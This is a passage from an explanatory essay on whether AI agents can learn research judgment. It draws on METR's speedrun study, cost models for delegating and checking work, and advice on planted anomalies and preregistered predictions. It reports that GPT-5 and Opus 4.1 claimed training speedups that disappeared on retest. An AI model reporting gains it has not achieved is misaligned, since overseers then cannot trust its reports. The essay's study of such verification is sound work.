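OpenAI's 2028 goal depends on agents learning to judge as they learned to code. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would already choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. The main evidence that agents will learn to judge is how fast models are improving. On TasteVal, the compute efficiency of the best models has been doubling every three months. Anthropic compared models with its researchers on choosing the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

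There is also reason to expect the improvement to continue, because each finished experiment gives some evidence of whether running it was a good idea. A company that runs thousands of experiments therefore collects examples of good and bad research decisions that it can train models on. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their trend would imply if it carried over to real AI research by substituting it into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. With this substitution, which they call naive, the probability of a "taste-only singularity" (runaway progress driven by better research taste alone) rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

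Choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project. In the Anthropic comparison, a session was already under way, so someone had picked the problem. The same summary lists choosing which problems matter and recognizing a dead end as things people still do better. These skills are hard to train because a poor choice of problem may take a year to show, while a poor next step shows up within hours, and a lab chooses few problems. Anthropic seems to expect a middle course, in which gains compound but people still set the direction. It considers a stall in the trend the least likely of its three scenarios.

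Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, expect agents' judgment to lag behind their other abilities. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that agents have advanced where success is easy to verify, and that in much of AI research it isn't. In the paper, Kirgis and colleagues argue more concretely that an agent can't arrive at a good set of hypotheses, or at the decision to start over, by optimizing a score, because there is no score for either.

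Kapoor and Narayanan also invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a process. If agents make a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$\text{overall speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If agents do half of the work 100 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.98 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If agents could take on 80% of the work, the speedup would be 4.8, and at 95% it would be 16.8. Anthropic's code review queue is a small-scale example of this limit.

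The argument depends on f staying constant, but f has been growing. Some open-ended work can also become checkable. For instance, Wu and colleagues built a verifier that turned part of the dispute over group multiplication into a calculation. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that better training and scaffolds might overcome the agents' current limits, but they say they don't know how many further bottlenecks there are.

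Others think judgment matters less than either side assumes, because a large enough search can replace it. Wen and colleagues come closest to saying this. Their agents far outscored two researchers at training a strong model with a weak teacher. In a smaller example, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent spent two days trying about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model. It found about 20 that helped, which Karpathy had not found himself, and together they made training roughly 11% faster.

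Choosing among the 700 changes required no taste because it was done by score. But someone had to provide the score, and it has to keep measuring what it measured at the start. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that progress on verifiable tasks, such as making models more efficient, will spread to the rest of research. Whether it does depends partly on how much of the remaining progress can be made by search.

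### Shallow and deep improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. The agent is a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the low apples. People are slower but can reach all of them. Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A the money spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. Then

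$$\text{apples remaining}=\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

The agent's spending appears only in the first term, so no amount of it touches the high apples. The cheapest plan is to spend on agents until another dollar on them finds no more than a dollar spent on people, and to spend everything after that on people. The switch comes at

$$\bar{x}_A=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)\,r_H}$$

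Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person (λ = 0.6, r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1, with money in thousands of dollars). The group should spend about $2,600 on agents, which leaves 44% of the apples unfound. Another $2,600 on agents would leave 40%, while the same money spent on people would leave 34%.

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. A new, more capable model gives another quick gain, and then the returns fall off again. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of about a week of professional work on a well-studied problem, but elsewhere they put it at about a month, so the estimate is rough.

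They define a low apple as any improvement an agent can find. The NanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence on whether these improvements are also the shallow ones. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR (2026) sorted the records by how non-obvious the idea was. A shallow record might come from upgrading a software library or changing a setting, such as lowering a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15. A moderate one comes from adapting a known method in a way that takes expertise, and a deep one from a novel idea or one from a distant field. The top category, breakthroughs, includes the Muon optimizer, a new rule for updating a network's parameters.

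Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Speedups multiply, so the deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. This supports the view that search is enough, but training time in the contest leaves out much of what made the deep ideas valuable. Developers later used Muon, for example, to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the contest's model, whereas a well-tuned setting may be useless outside the contest.

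Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of them as deep. METR gives this little weight because the sample is small and recent human records look similar. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded these four records or how much direction the people gave the agents.

METR (2026) then ran agents on the same contest, starting from a record set in March. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that people need about $2,500 of labor for each further 1% of speedup. It used this estimate to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent's gain falls behind what people would have achieved with the same money. Each run spent more than $10,000, and the horizons were between $0 and $3,000. The gains that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 reported were noise, since they disappeared when METR tested the final code again.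 GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though only about 70% of their changes were good enough to merge.

At $2,500 per 1%, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a speedup of about 1.2%. METR concludes that autonomous agents haven't dramatically changed progress on this problem, though people working with agents might do better than either alone. METR's test predates the latest models and used an inefficient setup. METR also warns that because solutions to this problem are cheap to verify, the test could overstate how useful agents are for the rest of AI research.

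Most of deep learning science has no measure of progress as clear as a stopwatch time, so the model applies to it only loosely. Any agent can rerun the induction score on a new network. But in 2022 it was hard to look at the weights of a network that adds numbers and think of waves, and nobody had measured how hard discoveries in the field could get.

### A procedure for a research group

A group can start by asking, for each of the six steps of a finding, whether checking an agent's work costs less than having a person do the step. Agents are usually cheap when they succeed. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that few of the tasks an agent can do would cost less if a person did them. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that on tasks where current models succeed half the time, they cost about 3% as much as a person. The time people spend checking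 therefore often costs more than running the agent.

Let D be the cost of having a person do the task, a the agent's cost, C the cost of checking and p the agent's success rate. If a person does the task over whenever the agent fails, delegating costs a + C + (1 − p)D on average. That beats doing the task by hand when

$$C<pD-a$$

If the agent succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) and a = 0.03D, checking has to take less than 47% of the time needed to do the task. For a ten-hour task, the limit is 4.7 hours. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, the limit falls to 42 minutes. The formula holds only if the check catches every failure. Otherwise, the group also has to account for the harm of believing a wrong result.

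Applied to the evidence in the preceding sections, the test suggests roughly this division for late 2026.

| Step | Give to the agent | Keep for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Search the literature and list candidates | Choose, because a bad choice may take months to show |
| Experiment | Search over recipes and settings, if there is a score | Choose the score and hold back a secret test |
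| Anomaly | Rerun, log and flag | Look at what the agent flagged |
| Measure | Build planted controls and audit test questions | Define the property |
| Mechanism | Run ablations and compare precisely stated explanations | Decide what the explanation should explain |
| Stopping | List objections to the draft | Decide which objections are fatal |

The group should then run a shadow evaluation on one of its unpublished results, without giving the agent access to the group's files. A full project takes days to grade, so a small group could test one step at a time, for example by giving the agent the logs in which the group first noticed something strange. It helps to write the grading criteria before reading the agent's work, because people tend to prefer their own approach. Each result can be used for only a limited time, since later models may learn it from the published paper.

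To measure how often the agent notices anomalies, the group plants some by changing a few runs on purpose. It then counts how many of these the agent flags and how many ordinary runs it flags by mistake. One realistic planted anomaly is a setting that has no effect. The agent system Station found a bug of this kind in the NanoGPT code, where the compiled program had ignored a parameter for months without any of the human contributors noticing. Some of the planted anomalies should be true but odd results, which InquiTree didn't include. The group also needs to plant enough anomalies to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the agent catches 16 out of 20, its real detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

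People and agents should both write down their predictions before an experiment runs. Zhu and Wu's plasma physics system enforces this in software. When a simulation refutes a conjecture, the agent may propose a revised one, but it has to register the new prediction and the planned tests first, and only runs that start afterwards count. It can't widen the predicted range to cover the result or drop cases that don't fit without giving a physical reason. Separate reviewer agents, rather than the agent itself, approve its claims.

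In one study, the conjecture predicted that the rate of magnetic reconnection falls with a slope between −0.55 and −0.45 on a logarithmic scale. The reviewer delayed the verdict until the agent had repeated the calculation on a finer grid. The final range for the slope was −0.43 to −0.32, which refuted the conjecture. The agent then proposed two revised theories, both of which predicted rates 25 to 31% too low. The system recorded the failures and ended the study with the question still open. A deep learning group can get most of the benefit of this process by saving its predictions to a timestamped file before starting a training run.

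Finally, the group has to repeat the tests with each new generation of models. Someone who tried GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 on the speedrun would have concluded that agents find only noise, but less than a year later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The retest needs a problem that agents haven't already worked on, because once one agent has found the easy improvements, the next will look worse than it is.

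### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a group reruns an experiment 200 times with different seeds and settings, and four of the runs contain a real anomaly. A person needs half an hour to examine a run, so examining all of them would take 100 hours. Suppose also that an agent reads the logs first, and that in tests with planted anomalies it detected 80% and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary runs.

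| | Real anomalies | Ordinary runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Flagged by the agent | 3.2 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.8 | 176.4 | 177.2 |

The agent flags about 23 runs, of which about three contain real anomalies. The person spends about 11 hours on them instead of 100 and misses about one anomaly. A flagged run is seven times as likely as an average run to contain an anomaly, so each flag is worth reading carefully, though the person may be tempted to stop doing so because six out of seven flags are false alarms.

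Spot checks are a poor way to find the run the agent missed. Examining 20 of the unflagged runs at random would take ten hours and have about a 9% chance of finding it. Running the same agent again may not help much either, because it will probably overlook the same things.

The group saves about 89 hours and misses 0.8 anomalies on average, or about 110 hours saved per anomaly missed. That is worthwhile for routine measurements, but if the group is looking for a new phenomenon like grokking, the agent should flag more runs. Suppose that with a looser threshold the agent caught 95% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 30% of ordinary runs. The person would examine about 63 runs in 31 hours and miss 0.2 anomalies on average. That is 20 more hours of work to find 0.6 more anomalies, or about 33 hours for each.

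The agent's 80% detection rate was measured on anomalies that the group had thought to plant. The rate could be far lower for a kind that nobody had imagined. At 40%, the agent would miss more than half of the real anomalies. It would still flag about 21 runs and take up about 11 hours of the person's time, so the workload would look normal.
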